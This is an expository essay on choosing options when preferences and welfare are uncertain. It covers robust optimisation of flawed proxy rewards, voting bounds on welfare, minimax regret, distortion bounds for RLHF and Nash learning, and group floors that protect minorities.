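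For a policy that always picks X, E_π[R] is 2.41 and χ² is 19, so the formula gives 1.30 − 3.06, or about −1.75 standard deviations. This corresponds to the 1.82 points of average welfare lost under hypothesis 2 by moving from the base distribution (5.82) to X (4.0). The bound is exact because hypothesis 2 differs from the proxy only on X, so it is the worst reward function for this policy.

A policy can avoid the penalty altogether by raising each option's probability linearly with its proxy reward, as happens under the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared policy in the earlier comparison picks X 17% of the time, and its E_π[R] and χ² are both 1. Its guaranteed improvement is 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.56 points, which matches the rise in the average under hypothesis 2, from 5.82 to 6.38.

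The same formula gives the correlation a policy needs to guarantee that it meets a satisficer's target. If the target is to do no worse than the reference policy, always picking X needs a correlation of at least 0.83, while the chi-squared policy needs only a positive correlation.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic, blood-sugar management and tomato watering, and in training a language model. Each had a flawed proxy. The traffic proxy rewarded speed instead of short commutes, and the pandemic proxy left out political costs. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion. The main baseline was occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), an earlier method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty based on the same divergence. They also tested a version of the method for rewards that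 are a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration.

Both new methods were competitive with ORPO on the true reward and had better worst-case returns, which is unsurprising because they maximize worst-case return. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The general method had the highest average return and the lowest variance across a wide range of correlations. Part of its advantage came from better estimates of how far each policy had moved from the reference policy, since ORPO also improved when its estimator was trained for longer. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models achieved only a limited improvement in true reward over the reference policy.

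The version based on features did best when it had the right list of features. Its performance declined when the true reward depended on features missing from that list. A planner would make a similar mistake by leaving out something that matters mainly to a minority.

The true correlation is unknown in practice, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled method exists for choosing ρ. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. This procedure can't show that the true correlation is as high as the chosen value. If it is lower, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

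## Choosing when votes leave welfare undetermined

Two populations can vote identically and still differ in which option gives them the higher average welfare. A chooser with only votes must therefore decide without knowing which option is better. One approach is to bound the average welfare each option could produce and compare the worst cases.

### What a referendum reveals about welfare

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) studies a referendum between a status quo and a proposal. All utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale. Everyone votes, nobody is indifferent, and each person votes for the option that gives them more utility. A planner can measure how well the status quo serves people because they already live under it, but the proposal is untried, and the planner knows only its share of the vote.

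The vote limits how good or bad the proposal could be on average:

1. People who voted for the proposal would get more from it than from the status quo, and at most 1.
2. People who voted against it would get less from it than from the status quo, and at least 0.
3. In the worst case, supporters gain almost nothing and opponents fall to 0. In the best case, supporters rise to 1 and opponents lose almost nothing.

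Let v be the proposal's share of the vote, a₁ the average utility that its supporters get from the status quo, and a₀ the average that its opponents get. The proposal's average welfare then lies between these bounds:

v × a₁ < W(proposal) < v + (1 − v) × a₀

Suppose 60% vote for the proposal and everyone gets 0.5 from the status quo. The proposal's average could be anywhere from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If everyone gets 0.7 from the status quo, the range is 0.42 to 0.88. Both ranges contain the status quo's average, and Manski shows that this is always the case unless the vote is unanimous.

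Some writers have been more hopeful that majority voting promotes welfare. The legal scholar John Hart Ely suggested in 1977 that people who care little about an issue are less likely to vote, so turnout reflects strength of preference. The social choice theorist Marcus Pivato called it a mild assumption that majority voting selects the policy with the highest average welfare. Manski replies that majority voting and average welfare are unrelated without some restriction on people's utilities.

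### The worst outcome and the largest regret

A maximin planner picks the option with the best worst case. The status quo has a known average welfare, and the proposal might do worse, so this planner keeps the status quo whatever the vote. Suppose everyone gets 0.5 from the status quo and 99% vote for the proposal. The proposal's average then lies between 0.495 and 0.995. The planner still rejects it, giving up a possible gain of 0.495 to avoid a possible loss of 0.005.

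Minimax regret instead picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of option x under hypothesis h is its shortfall from the best one available:

R(x, h) = max W(y, h) over all options y − W(x, h)

Let m be the status quo's average utility. Keeping the status quo is most regrettable if the proposal would have reached its upper bound, and adopting the proposal is most regrettable if it falls to its lower bound. Since m = v × a₁ + (1 − v) × a₀, the two largest regrets are:

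Keeping the status quo: v × (1 − a₁)

Adopting the proposal: (1 − v) × a₀

The first minus the second is v − m, so the planner adopts the proposal exactly when its vote share exceeds the status quo's average utility.

| | Status quo averages 0.5 | Status quo averages 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the proposal | 60% | 60% |
| Largest regret from keeping the status quo | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Largest regret from adopting the proposal | 0.20 | 0.28 |
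| Minimax regret choice | Proposal | Status quo |

Majority rule would adopt the proposal in both cases. It would also reject a proposal with 40% of the vote when the status quo averages only 0.3, whereas minimax regret would adopt it. Minimax regret requires more votes when the status quo is better because a change then has less to gain and more to lose. A planner who assigns probabilities and expects the proposal's welfare to be at the midpoint of its range makes the same choices as minimax regret. Manski knows of no voting procedure whose threshold rises with the welfare of the status quo, and thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

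But the threshold depends on how low utilities could fall. In the four-option example they range from −20 to 10, so the status quo's 5 points are five-sixths of the way up the scale and the threshold is about 83%. X would get 80% of the vote against S under either hypothesis, so a planner who knew only the result of this vote would keep S. If nobody's utility could fall below 0, S would be halfway up the scale, and X's 80% would easily exceed the 50% threshold. The planner cannot tell from the vote which scale is right.

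### Rules that ignore the evidence

Better data may not make a maximin planner any more willing to adopt a new policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) considers a policymaker with noisy estimates of a new policy's effects, for example from other countries. It proves that never adopting the policy, whatever the data show, can give the highest guaranteed welfare. This holds when the status quo's worst possible result can occur in a situation where the new policy would be no better.

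The proof uses the situations where the status quo is at least as good as the new policy. In these situations, no decision rule can do better than keeping the status quo, and the worst of them therefore limits what any rule can guarantee. Always keeping the status quo reaches that limit, so a rule that uses the data cannot guarantee more.

Minimax regret does respond to data, but it may not select a single rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many rules minimize the largest expected regret when the evidence leaves a wide enough range of possible effects. In their main example, the policymaker has an estimate of the policy's effect in the most similar country, and the true effect at home could differ from the true effect there by up to 18.75 units. Under one optimal rule, the share of people who get the policy rises linearly from zero at an estimate of −18.75 to 100% at 18.75.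 Under another, the share follows a cumulative normal curve and reaches only about 90% at 18.75. They suggest the linear rule because it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates.

One way to hedge is to give the proposal to only part of the population. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a formula for the best split when the bounds are known. If average welfare is m under the status quo and between L and U under the proposal, the share who should get the proposal is (U − m)/(U − L). In the referendum where everyone gets 0.5 from the status quo, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and the largest regret falls from 0.20 to 0.12. A partial rollout can also show how the proposal affects people. But splitting is impossible when a proposal has to apply to everyone, as a town's constitution does.

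### Whether to favor the status quo

Rejecting a proposal that 99% of people want seems like a fault in the maximin rule, especially since the rule favors the status quo only because its welfare is known. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options are uncertain and could be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to keep the status quo. A planner who wants to protect existing arrangements would do better to adopt an explicit presumption in their favor and state how strong it is.

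There are good reasons for some presumption of this kind. People can vote again on a rejected proposal, but they may be unable to reverse a harmful one. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner is also likely to overrate a proposal picked from many candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. It requires more agreement for the AI to act than to block an action.

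Requiring 90% agreement would protect group B in the four-option example. Only 80% of people prefer X or Z to the status quo, while everybody prefers Y, so only Y could replace it. But a high threshold can do harm when the status quo is bad. If everyone gets 0.2 from the status quo and 60% vote for change, the proposal's average welfare is between 0.12 and 0.68. A two-thirds requirement would block it, giving up a possible gain of 0.48 to avoid a possible loss of 0.08. A high threshold is therefore easiest to defend when the status quo is tolerable for everyone and the action is hard to undo, and much harder to defend when a minority needs the change.

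### Minimax regret with four options

The two hypotheses in the four-option example give the planner more information than a vote would. X has the highest average under hypothesis 1, at 8.8, and Z has the highest under hypothesis 2, at 7.2.

| Option | Regret, hypothesis 1 | Regret, hypothesis 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Z | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Y | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
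| S | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

Minimax regret picks Z and ranks the status quo last, without using the probabilities of the hypotheses. Maximin also picks Z, because Z is certain to average 7.2 and no other option can guarantee as much. Maximin no longer favors the status quo once the evidence guarantees that another option is better.

If the planner can use a lottery, choosing X with probability 1/3 and Z otherwise reduces the largest expected regret to about 1.07. But this brings back the risk of X, under which group B would lose 25 points if hypothesis 2 is true, whereas Z gives it 0. Minimizing regret about average welfare protects group B no more than maximizing average welfare does.

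Adding an option that the planner would never choose can also change the result. Suppose a fifth option averages 11 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. Its largest regret is 7.2, so the planner would never pick it. But it raises Z's largest regret to 3.8 and leaves X's at 3.2, so the planner switches from Z to X.

### Incomplete rankings and the next question

Often the planner hasn't seen everyone's full ranking. Researchers first approached this problem by asking which candidates would win under at least one way of filling in the gaps and which would win under every way. Dey (2017) notes in *Manipulative Elicitation* that the first list is often long and the second often empty. In 2011, Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier proposed minimax regret as an alternative. The planner finds, for each candidate, the completion of the rankings in which that candidate falls furthest behind the winner,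 and then picks the candidate whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose ten residents vote on three possible opening days for a library, and the town uses Borda count, giving 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place. Four rank the days Sunday, Monday, Saturday, and three rank them Monday, Saturday, Sunday. The other three have said only that they prefer Saturday to Sunday.

| Opening | Points so far | Least favorable completion for the last three | Largest regret |
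|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | Saturday, Sunday, Monday | 1 |
| Sunday | 8 | Monday, Saturday, Sunday | 8 |
| Saturday | 3 | Monday, Saturday, Sunday | 10 |

Monday is the choice, since it can lose by at most one point. Lu and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask next. Here the town could usefully ask one of the last three residents whether they prefer Monday to Sunday. If they do, Monday wins however the other two complete their rankings, and the town can stop asking. Two of the resident's three possible rankings put Monday above Sunday, whereas asking about Monday and Saturday would settle the matter under only one of the three. The town could also stop earlier, if it considers a possible loss of one point good enough.

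Whoever chooses the questions gains some power over the result. Dey describes an election in which each voter names one favorite. One voter ranks candidate w first, and everyone else ranks x first. A manipulator asks each voter only which candidates they rank below w. The answers guarantee w one vote but don't guarantee any other candidate a vote, so w has the smallest maximum regret and wins. For a broad class of voting rules, Dey proves that such a scheme can make any candidate the sole winner unless that candidate has the worst possible score. Requiring a minimum number of voters to compare each pair of candidates makes the scheme computationally hard to find in general, although particular cases may still be easy.

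This kind of regret is also measured in points, which may have little to do with welfare. In the four-option example, the only unknown in the rankings is whether group B ranks X above Z. X wins the Borda count either way, so its largest possible regret is zero and the method gives no reason to collect more information. But X could still lower group B's welfare by 1 point or by 25.

### Distortion

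Distortion turns the possible loss of welfare into a single number for each voting rule or training method. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the welfare that the method achieves from limited preference data:

distortion = largest value of W(best option) / W(chosen option), over all possible populations

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 3 means it might achieve only a third of the possible welfare. Because distortion is a ratio, it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale.

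If people always vote for the option they prefer, Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best randomized rules have distortion that grows with the number of options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) obtains much better bounds by assuming that people answer with some randomness. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β multiplies the difference between two utilities, so a larger β means more consistent answers. These answers carry some information about strength of preference, but not enough to determine average welfare.

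Suppose β is 5. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option a and 0 from everything else. The other 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the other options. Every pairing then splits 50–50, because the minority's near-certain votes for a balance the majority's slight preference against it. Option a averages about 0.20 and each of the others about 0.08, but nothing in the vote shares distinguishes a from the rest. Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

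D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For large β this is about β/2, so the worst case gets worse as voters become more consistent, because their votes reveal less about how much they care.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

One method, the maximal lottery, achieves this bound exactly. It is a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise, majorities can form a cycle. Suppose a beats b by 20 percentage points, b beats c by 40, and c beats a by 60. The maximal lottery then picks a with probability 1/3, b with 1/2 and c with 1/6. Against b, for example, it wins by 20 points when it draws a and loses by 40 when it draws c, but it draws a twice as often, so its average margin is zero.

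Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. It uses no reward model and, as Halpern and colleagues explain, trains the policy by having it compete against versions of itself. The aim is a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same KL limit.

The proof that this limits distortion takes three steps:

1. The chance that someone prefers x to y is a curve in the utility difference. On the positive side it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, and above the straight line to its value at a difference of 1, which has slope βℓ, where ℓ = (1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2)/β.
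2. Averaging over people gives P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (W(x)/4 − ℓ × W(y)), which connects vote shares to average welfare.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average welfare. Putting the Nash policy in place of x and the best policy in place of y makes the left side at least zero, so W(best)/W(Nash) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(β).

Standard reward learning ranks options by Borda count, and without a KL limit it picks the Borda winner. The proof for Borda count has to use the inequality twice, first to compare the winner with the average option and then with the best one, so the resulting bound is D(β)².

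| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for Borda count could be lower than this limit, but Gölz and colleagues show that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the figure for Nash learning.

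In the four-option example, group A's 80% share makes X beat every other option if people answer without error, so Nash learning would pick X under both hypotheses. Now suppose β is 5 on a scale that runs from 0 at −20 points to 1 at 10 points. Under hypothesis 2, group A only slightly prefers X to Z, so its answers are mixed, while group B almost always picks Z. Z then beats X by 56% to 44% and also beats Y and S, so Nash learning picks Z. Under hypothesis 1, it still picks X. Each choice has the highest average welfare available under its hypothesis, but Borda count would make the same choices here.

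### When the data and the model don't match

Reward learning compares much less favorably when the trained model has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's distortion stays at D(β).

Their construction has three options, a, b and c. Suppose β is 10 and 4,999 people in 5,000 get a utility of 0.1 from a, 0 from b and 1 from c. The remaining person gets 1 from b and 0 from the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, so the rewards of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Both almost always lose, but the one person who prefers b raises its win rate to about 0.025%, just above the 0.022% for a, so b gets the higher reward.

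This would do no harm if the model could produce c. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps c rare. RLHF then pushes the model toward b, which averages 0.0002, even though a averages about 0.1, roughly 500 times as much. Nash learning compares a with b directly and picks a, because people prefer a 73% of the time.

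For this to happen, c has to appear more than 20,000 times as often in the comparisons as a or b. The result therefore reflects a mismatch between the data and the model more than disagreement among users. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) quantifies the effect of this mismatch for a version of RLHF that limits the size of rewards. In a representative case, it shows that distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. A thousandfold mismatch gives a B of about 6.9, and a millionfold mismatch only doubles it. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, the same rate as the best possible method.

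Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train. Nash learning still has the smaller guaranteed loss and doesn't depend on that precaution, but the worst-case gap between the methods is much narrower than the exponential result suggests.

All these bounds concern the average over the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. Its method, GLHF, uses what an AI system knows about each user's account to give different people different lotteries. It maintains a lottery for each group named in advance, combines the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion of at most D(β) for every named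 group at once, even when groups overlap.

In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The error for each group depends on how many of its members are sampled, so a group that makes up 1% of the population requires a total sample about 20 times as large as one that makes up 20%. The method also requires a system that can give different groups different outcomes, which a chatbot could do but a planner choosing one law for everyone could not.

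### Robust Pareto principles

Economists have also asked what people's agreement implies when they are unsure of the facts. The ordinary Pareto principle says that if everyone prefers one policy to another, society should too. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) applies this principle to people who each consider a range of probabilities plausible. Someone "unambiguously" prefers a policy if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in their range.

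The first of their two principles is that society should follow every unanimous unambiguous preference. If people's tastes differ enough, this principle requires society to maximize a weighted sum of utilities and use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under a European climate policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. The European Commission should then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

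This principle gives no guidance when the ranges don't overlap, unless society ignores somebody. If the French range were 10% to 30%, no probability would satisfy both governments. The second principle covers only choices between policies whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way. It allows society to use any weighted average of probabilities that people find plausible, so anything from 10% to 60% is allowed in either version of the example. This always gives some guidance, but less than the first principle gives when the ranges overlap.

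Suppose group A thinks the chance of hypothesis 2 is between 10% and 30%, and group B thinks it is between 20% and 50%. The overlap is 20% to 30%. X then has an expected average welfare between 7.36 and 7.84, which is always above Z's 7.2, so a planner who weights everyone equally would choose X. Under the second principle the range is 10% to 50%, and X's expected average welfare is between 6.4 and 8.32. The planner still has to decide how much weight to give the low end, and would choose Z if that weight is above about 0.58.

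Neither principle fixes the weights on different people's utilities, so neither determines how much group B's losses should count. With these ranges, Y over S is the only preference both groups hold unambiguously. Both would also prefer X to Z if hypothesis 1 were certain, but group B gives hypothesis 2 too much probability to hold that preference. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, finds a further problem with the second principle. A planner who also worries that everyone's probabilities may be wrong, and maximizes welfare with that in mind, ends up adopting one individual's belief instead of combining everyone's.

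### Robust voting rules

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) studies how to choose a group's voting rule for a series of yes-or-no decisions before anyone knows what they will be about. It measures how well a rule serves each person by their "responsiveness," the probability that the result matches their preference. If everyone's responsiveness is below one-half, the group would do better to reverse every decision. A rule is robust if, under every probability distribution of preferences that the planner choosing the rule considers possible, at least one person's responsiveness is above one-half.

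Requiring a two-thirds majority can fail this test. Suppose a group of nine needs six votes to approve a proposal, and every proposal has exactly five supporters, with each person equally likely to be among them. The group rejects every proposal, so four people get their way each time and everyone's responsiveness is 4/9. The rule is still robust if the planner can rule out such patterns of preference.

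If the planner can't rule out any pattern, Nakada and colleagues prove that the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules without ties. Such a rule gives each person a non-negative weight and picks the side with the greater total. Simple majority rule with an odd number of voters qualifies, but so does a dictatorship, which gives all the weight to one person. The test doesn't help a planner choose between them. Majority rule passes even if the same 80% of people outvote the same 20% on every issue. Responsiveness measures only how often people get their way, so a 25-point loss for group B counts no more than a one-point loss.

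## Protecting minorities when their preferences are uncertain

In the four-option example, Z is safe only for average welfare, which is 7.2 whichever hypothesis is true. Maximin, minimax regret and DRO all select Z for this reason, as does a maximizer that uses the mean, even though Z reduces the utility of group B, a fifth of the population, from 5 under the status quo to 0.

### Robustness and protection are separate properties

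A rule is robust to ignorance if its choice turns out acceptable whichever plausible hypothesis is true. It protects minorities if its choice is acceptable for every group. A rule can have either property without the other, as a group floor of 4 shows:

| | Checked under the most likely hypothesis | Checked under every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | X | Z |
| Highest average welfare among options that give each group at least 4 | X | Y |

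If the chooser checks the floor only against hypothesis 1, X passes because it gives group B exactly 4. But X gives group B −20 if hypothesis 2 is true. Checking the average under every hypothesis avoids that outcome but leads to Z. The chooser reaches Y only by requiring the floor to hold under both hypotheses.

If each group must get at least 5 under each hypothesis, only Y and S remain, and Y is chosen because its average welfare is higher (6.8 versus 5.0). Compared with Z, Y gives each member of group A 2 points less and each member of group B 6 more. Better data would not remove the need for the floor, because under either hypothesis the option with the highest average leaves group B worse off than the status quo does.

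When preferences are uncertain, a chooser must set both the level of the floor and how sure to be that every group reaches it. Requiring that the floor be met under every hypothesis would rule out X even if hypothesis 2 had a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The chooser could instead require a 95% probability that every group reaches the floor. X would still fail, because the probability that it meets a floor of 4 is only 60%.

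### Robust plans for four water utilities

Water planners in North Carolina faced the same problem. Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill lie close together in the state's Research Triangle, where water has gone from abundant to scarce. The cities can transfer water among themselves because some have more stored, relative to demand, than others. A plan has to settle, for example, how high the risk of running short must be before a utility restricts water use (Reed and Herman, 2016, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*).

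Herman, Zeff and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond optimality*, worried that an "optimal" plan may fail if its assumptions about the future are wrong. They used a form of threshold satisficing, calculating the share of simulated futures in which a plan meets set standards, and did this separately for each utility instead of once for the region.

Trindade, Reed and colleagues (2017) found in *Reducing regional drought vulnerabilities and multi-city robustness conflicts* that making any one of four neighboring cities' water utilities as robust as possible could make the other three much less robust. They therefore looked for strategies that the cities could coordinate.

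A regional average can hide such losses. Suppose one plan meets the standards in 95% of futures for three cities and in 50% for the fourth, while another meets them in 80% for all four. The first plan has the higher average, 84% to 80%, but the fourth city misses the standards in half of the futures. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Robustness Conflicts* defines this kind of conflict as the existence of "unacceptable compromises to some cooperating actors". Gold, Reed and colleagues argue that regional plans must balance the partners' interests equitably while navigating the power relationships between them. A minority within a single population often can't refuse to join a plan that harms it, though a city usually can.

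### Four ways to protect a group

Besides floors, a chooser can maximize the utility of the worst-off group, maximize Nash welfare (the product of everyone's utilities), or maximize a low quantile of utilities across people. If each rule has to hold up under both hypotheses, all four pick Y:

| Rule | X | Z | Y | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group floor of 5 | Fails | Fails | Passes, average 6.8 | Passes, average 5.0 |
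| Lowest group utility | −20 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Nash welfare, as a geometric mean | Undefined | 0 | 6.79 | 5.0 |
| 10% quantile across people | −20 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The rules give different results in other cases. Suppose a new option gives everyone 6.1. It ranks above Y under the worst-group rule, although each member of group A loses 0.9 points and each member of group B gains 0.1. With a floor of 5, Y still ranks higher, because only the average matters once every group has reached the floor.

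Nash welfare makes a milder trade-off. Halpern and colleagues compare giving everyone 2 with giving half the people 3 and the other half 1. Nash welfare ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Doubling one person's utility counts the same whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 5 to 10, so a gain of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone with less. But the rule requires positive utilities, and its ranking depends on where the scale puts zero. If we add 21 to every utility in the example to make them all positive, Z narrowly beats Y, 27.9 to 27.8. If we instead measure utilities as gains over the status quo, Y wins again because it is the only option that makes both groups better off.

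A quantile rule doesn't need a list of groups, which helps when nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Averaging over the worst-off tenth of people also reflects harm to groups too small to affect the 10% quantile. If 5% of people got −20 and everyone else got 10, that average would be −5 and the quantile would be 10.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes another adjustment, which subtracts α times the standard deviation of people's utilities from their mean. Z has a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 3.6, while Y has 6.8 and 0.4, so Y wins if α is above 0.125. But this formula can penalize gains that hurt nobody. If Y were changed to raise group A's utility from 7 to 12 while leaving group B's at 6, a chooser with α above 2 would prefer the original Y.

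### When no option satisfies everyone

Suppose the chooser sets the floor at 7. No option gives group B that much, so the floor rule selects nothing, while the other rules still pick Y. The chooser can fix this by lowering the floor until some option passes, which happens here at 6. Lowering a common floor this way always ends at the highest level that any option gives its worst-off group. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose this level as one possible floor, and then use average welfare to choose among the options that reach it.

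A rule can always return an answer without protecting anyone. If only X and Z were available, the worst-group rule would pick Z, because 0 is better than −20, and so would the 10% quantile. Nash welfare could not compare the two under hypothesis 2. A floor of 5 would reject both, so the chooser would at least know to look for better options before going ahead.

Some choosers, such as chatbots, can offer more than one option. Ge and colleagues consider choosing a set of options and scoring it by what each person gets from their favorite option in it. If people could choose between X and Y, group A would take X and group B would take Y, for an average of 9.2 under either hypothesis.

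### Does a floor give small groups a veto?

Suppose the choice is between Z and the status quo. Z would raise the average from 5.0 to 7.2, but a floor of 5 blocks it because group B would fall below 5. If group B were only 1% of the population, Z's average would be 8.91 and the floor would still block it. This is the basis for the complaint that floors give small groups a veto.

The level of a floor determines how much veto power it gives each group. A floor at the status quo lets any group block any change that makes it worse off. A floor of 0 lets group B block X, which might leave it with −20, but not Z. A floor meant to prevent severe harm therefore leaves much more room for change than a guarantee that nobody will lose.

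Compensation can also remove the conflict. If people could transfer utility one for one, each member of group A could give up 1.25 points of the gain from Z, providing 5 points for each member of group B. Members of group A would each end up with 7.75, still well above the status quo, and the average would stay at 7.2. The objection is stronger when nobody can arrange compensation, and also when a group can exaggerate its losses to block a proposal, since floors rely on what people report.

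Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their model, maximizing average welfare subject to floors is the same as maximizing a weighted average in which people whose floors bind get extra weight. In the four-option example, Y overtakes Z once each member of group B counts a third more than each member of group A. Under hypothesis 1, Y overtakes X only when each member of B counts six times as much as each member of A. A planner who finds sixfold weights excessive has a reason to lower the floor.

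They also tested floors on real choices from four domains: kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and responses from language models. They fitted a set of preferences to each person's choices and calculated how that person would fare under several methods compared with a random choice between the options. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people, maximizing average welfare left some of them worse off than random choice, as did RLHF and a policy that reproduces the expected effect of letting a randomly chosen person decide.

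Individual floors removed those harms but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. The loss arose because a small number of people had binding floors, and including them made everyone else worse off. This is the best evidence for the veto objection, but the floors applied to individuals. A group floor uses the group's average, so one person with unusual preferences has less influence on the result, but members who differ from the rest of their group also get less protection.

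The size of the problem should depend on what people disagree about. People often wanted opposite things in the trolley and language-model data, while in the kidney and food data they mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly. A floor is likely to bind less often when people differ mainly in the strength of their preferences.

### Small samples

Every rule that protects a group needs an estimate for that group. Suppose a planner surveys 1,000 people at random, and 5% of them belong to a minority. For a proportion p measured on n people, the standard error is:

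√(p(1 − p)/n)

If support for a proposal is near one-half, the standard error of its estimated support is √(0.25/50), or about 0.07, for the 50 minority members sampled and about 0.016 for the other 950 people. The minority's larger error hardly affects the estimate of average support, because the minority makes up only a twentieth of the total. But a worst-group rule gives that error full weight whenever the minority appears to be worst off.

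Suppose 55% of the minority really supports one option and 45% supports another, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. A sample of 50 people would rank the options in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With a sample of 950, this would happen less than once in 100,000 surveys.

Adding groups makes the problem worse. Suppose the population has 20 equal groups, support is 50% in all of them, and the planner surveys 50 people from each. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 37%. This is the optimizer's curse in reverse, because picking the lowest estimate selects for groups whose support the survey underestimates. A planner following a worst-group rule may then redesign a policy around a group that is no worse off than the others, and a new survey would probably point to a different one.

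Caution about estimation error can also hurt the minority. Suppose utilities within a minority have a standard deviation of 5, and the group's estimated mean utility from Y is 6, based on 50 answers. A planner who wants 95% confidence that the mean is above a floor of 5 would calculate a lower limit of 6 − 1.645 × 5/√50, or 4.84, and reject Y. The status quo is familiar and passes, so the minority misses an improvement for lack of data. With 68 answers and the same estimate, Y would pass.

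The most direct remedy is to survey more members of the minority. The planner would need 950 of them to match the precision of the majority's estimate. A random sample would need 19,000 people to include that many, while a survey that recruits 950 from each group would need 1,900. The planner would then weight each group's answers by its share of the population when calculating the overall average. Shrinking the minority's estimate toward the majority's also reduces noise, but it can erase the difference the floor is meant to protect.

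### What one answer per person cannot reveal

Large samples don't help if the survey asks the wrong kind of question. Ge and colleagues study what a chooser can learn by asking each person to compare one pair of options. As in the linear reward models described earlier, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. The weights form a vector θ of length 1, so everybody has the same overall strength of preference. The chooser can ask about any direction q (a pattern of differences between two options) as often as needed. In the main version of the model, people answer without error.

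Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average welfare:

1. A person chooses the option favored by q when θ · q is positive.
2. If the directions are random, the ones that a person favors point toward θ on average, because everything to either side of θ cancels out.
3. Averaging over people gives a multiple of the population's average weights, and those weights determine the average welfare of every option.

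This is consistent with the earlier example of two populations with identical votes and different averages, because people in that example differed in how much they cared overall, and the fixed length of θ rules out such differences. That assumption is serious for minorities because it excludes a group with more at stake in everything.

Even with this assumption, single comparisons don't reveal how unequally an option affects people. Suppose two towns are considering longer library hours and more children's books. In the first town, half the residents want longer hours, half oppose them just as strongly, and nobody cares about the books. In the second, residents split the same way over the books, and nobody cares about the hours. If residents with no preference answer at random, every possible question divides both towns 50–50.

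Longer hours would have an average utility of zero in both towns. In the first, half the residents would gain a point and half would lose one, while in the second nobody would be affected. Applying an egalitarian rule requires knowing which town is which, and one answer per resident can't show this, however many residents respond.

Two questions to the same person can. The chooser first asks whether residents want both changes or neither, then whether they would rather have only longer hours or only more books:

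| Resident | Both or neither? | Hours or books? |
|---|---|---|
| First town, for longer hours | Both | Hours |
| First town, against longer hours | Neither | Books |
| Second town, for more books | Both | Books |
| Second town, against more books | Neither | Hours |

Everyone who says "both" also says "hours" in the first town and "books" in the second. The two towns have the same totals for each question, so the chooser can see the difference only by keeping each person's answers together. Developers often discard the information about who gave which answer.

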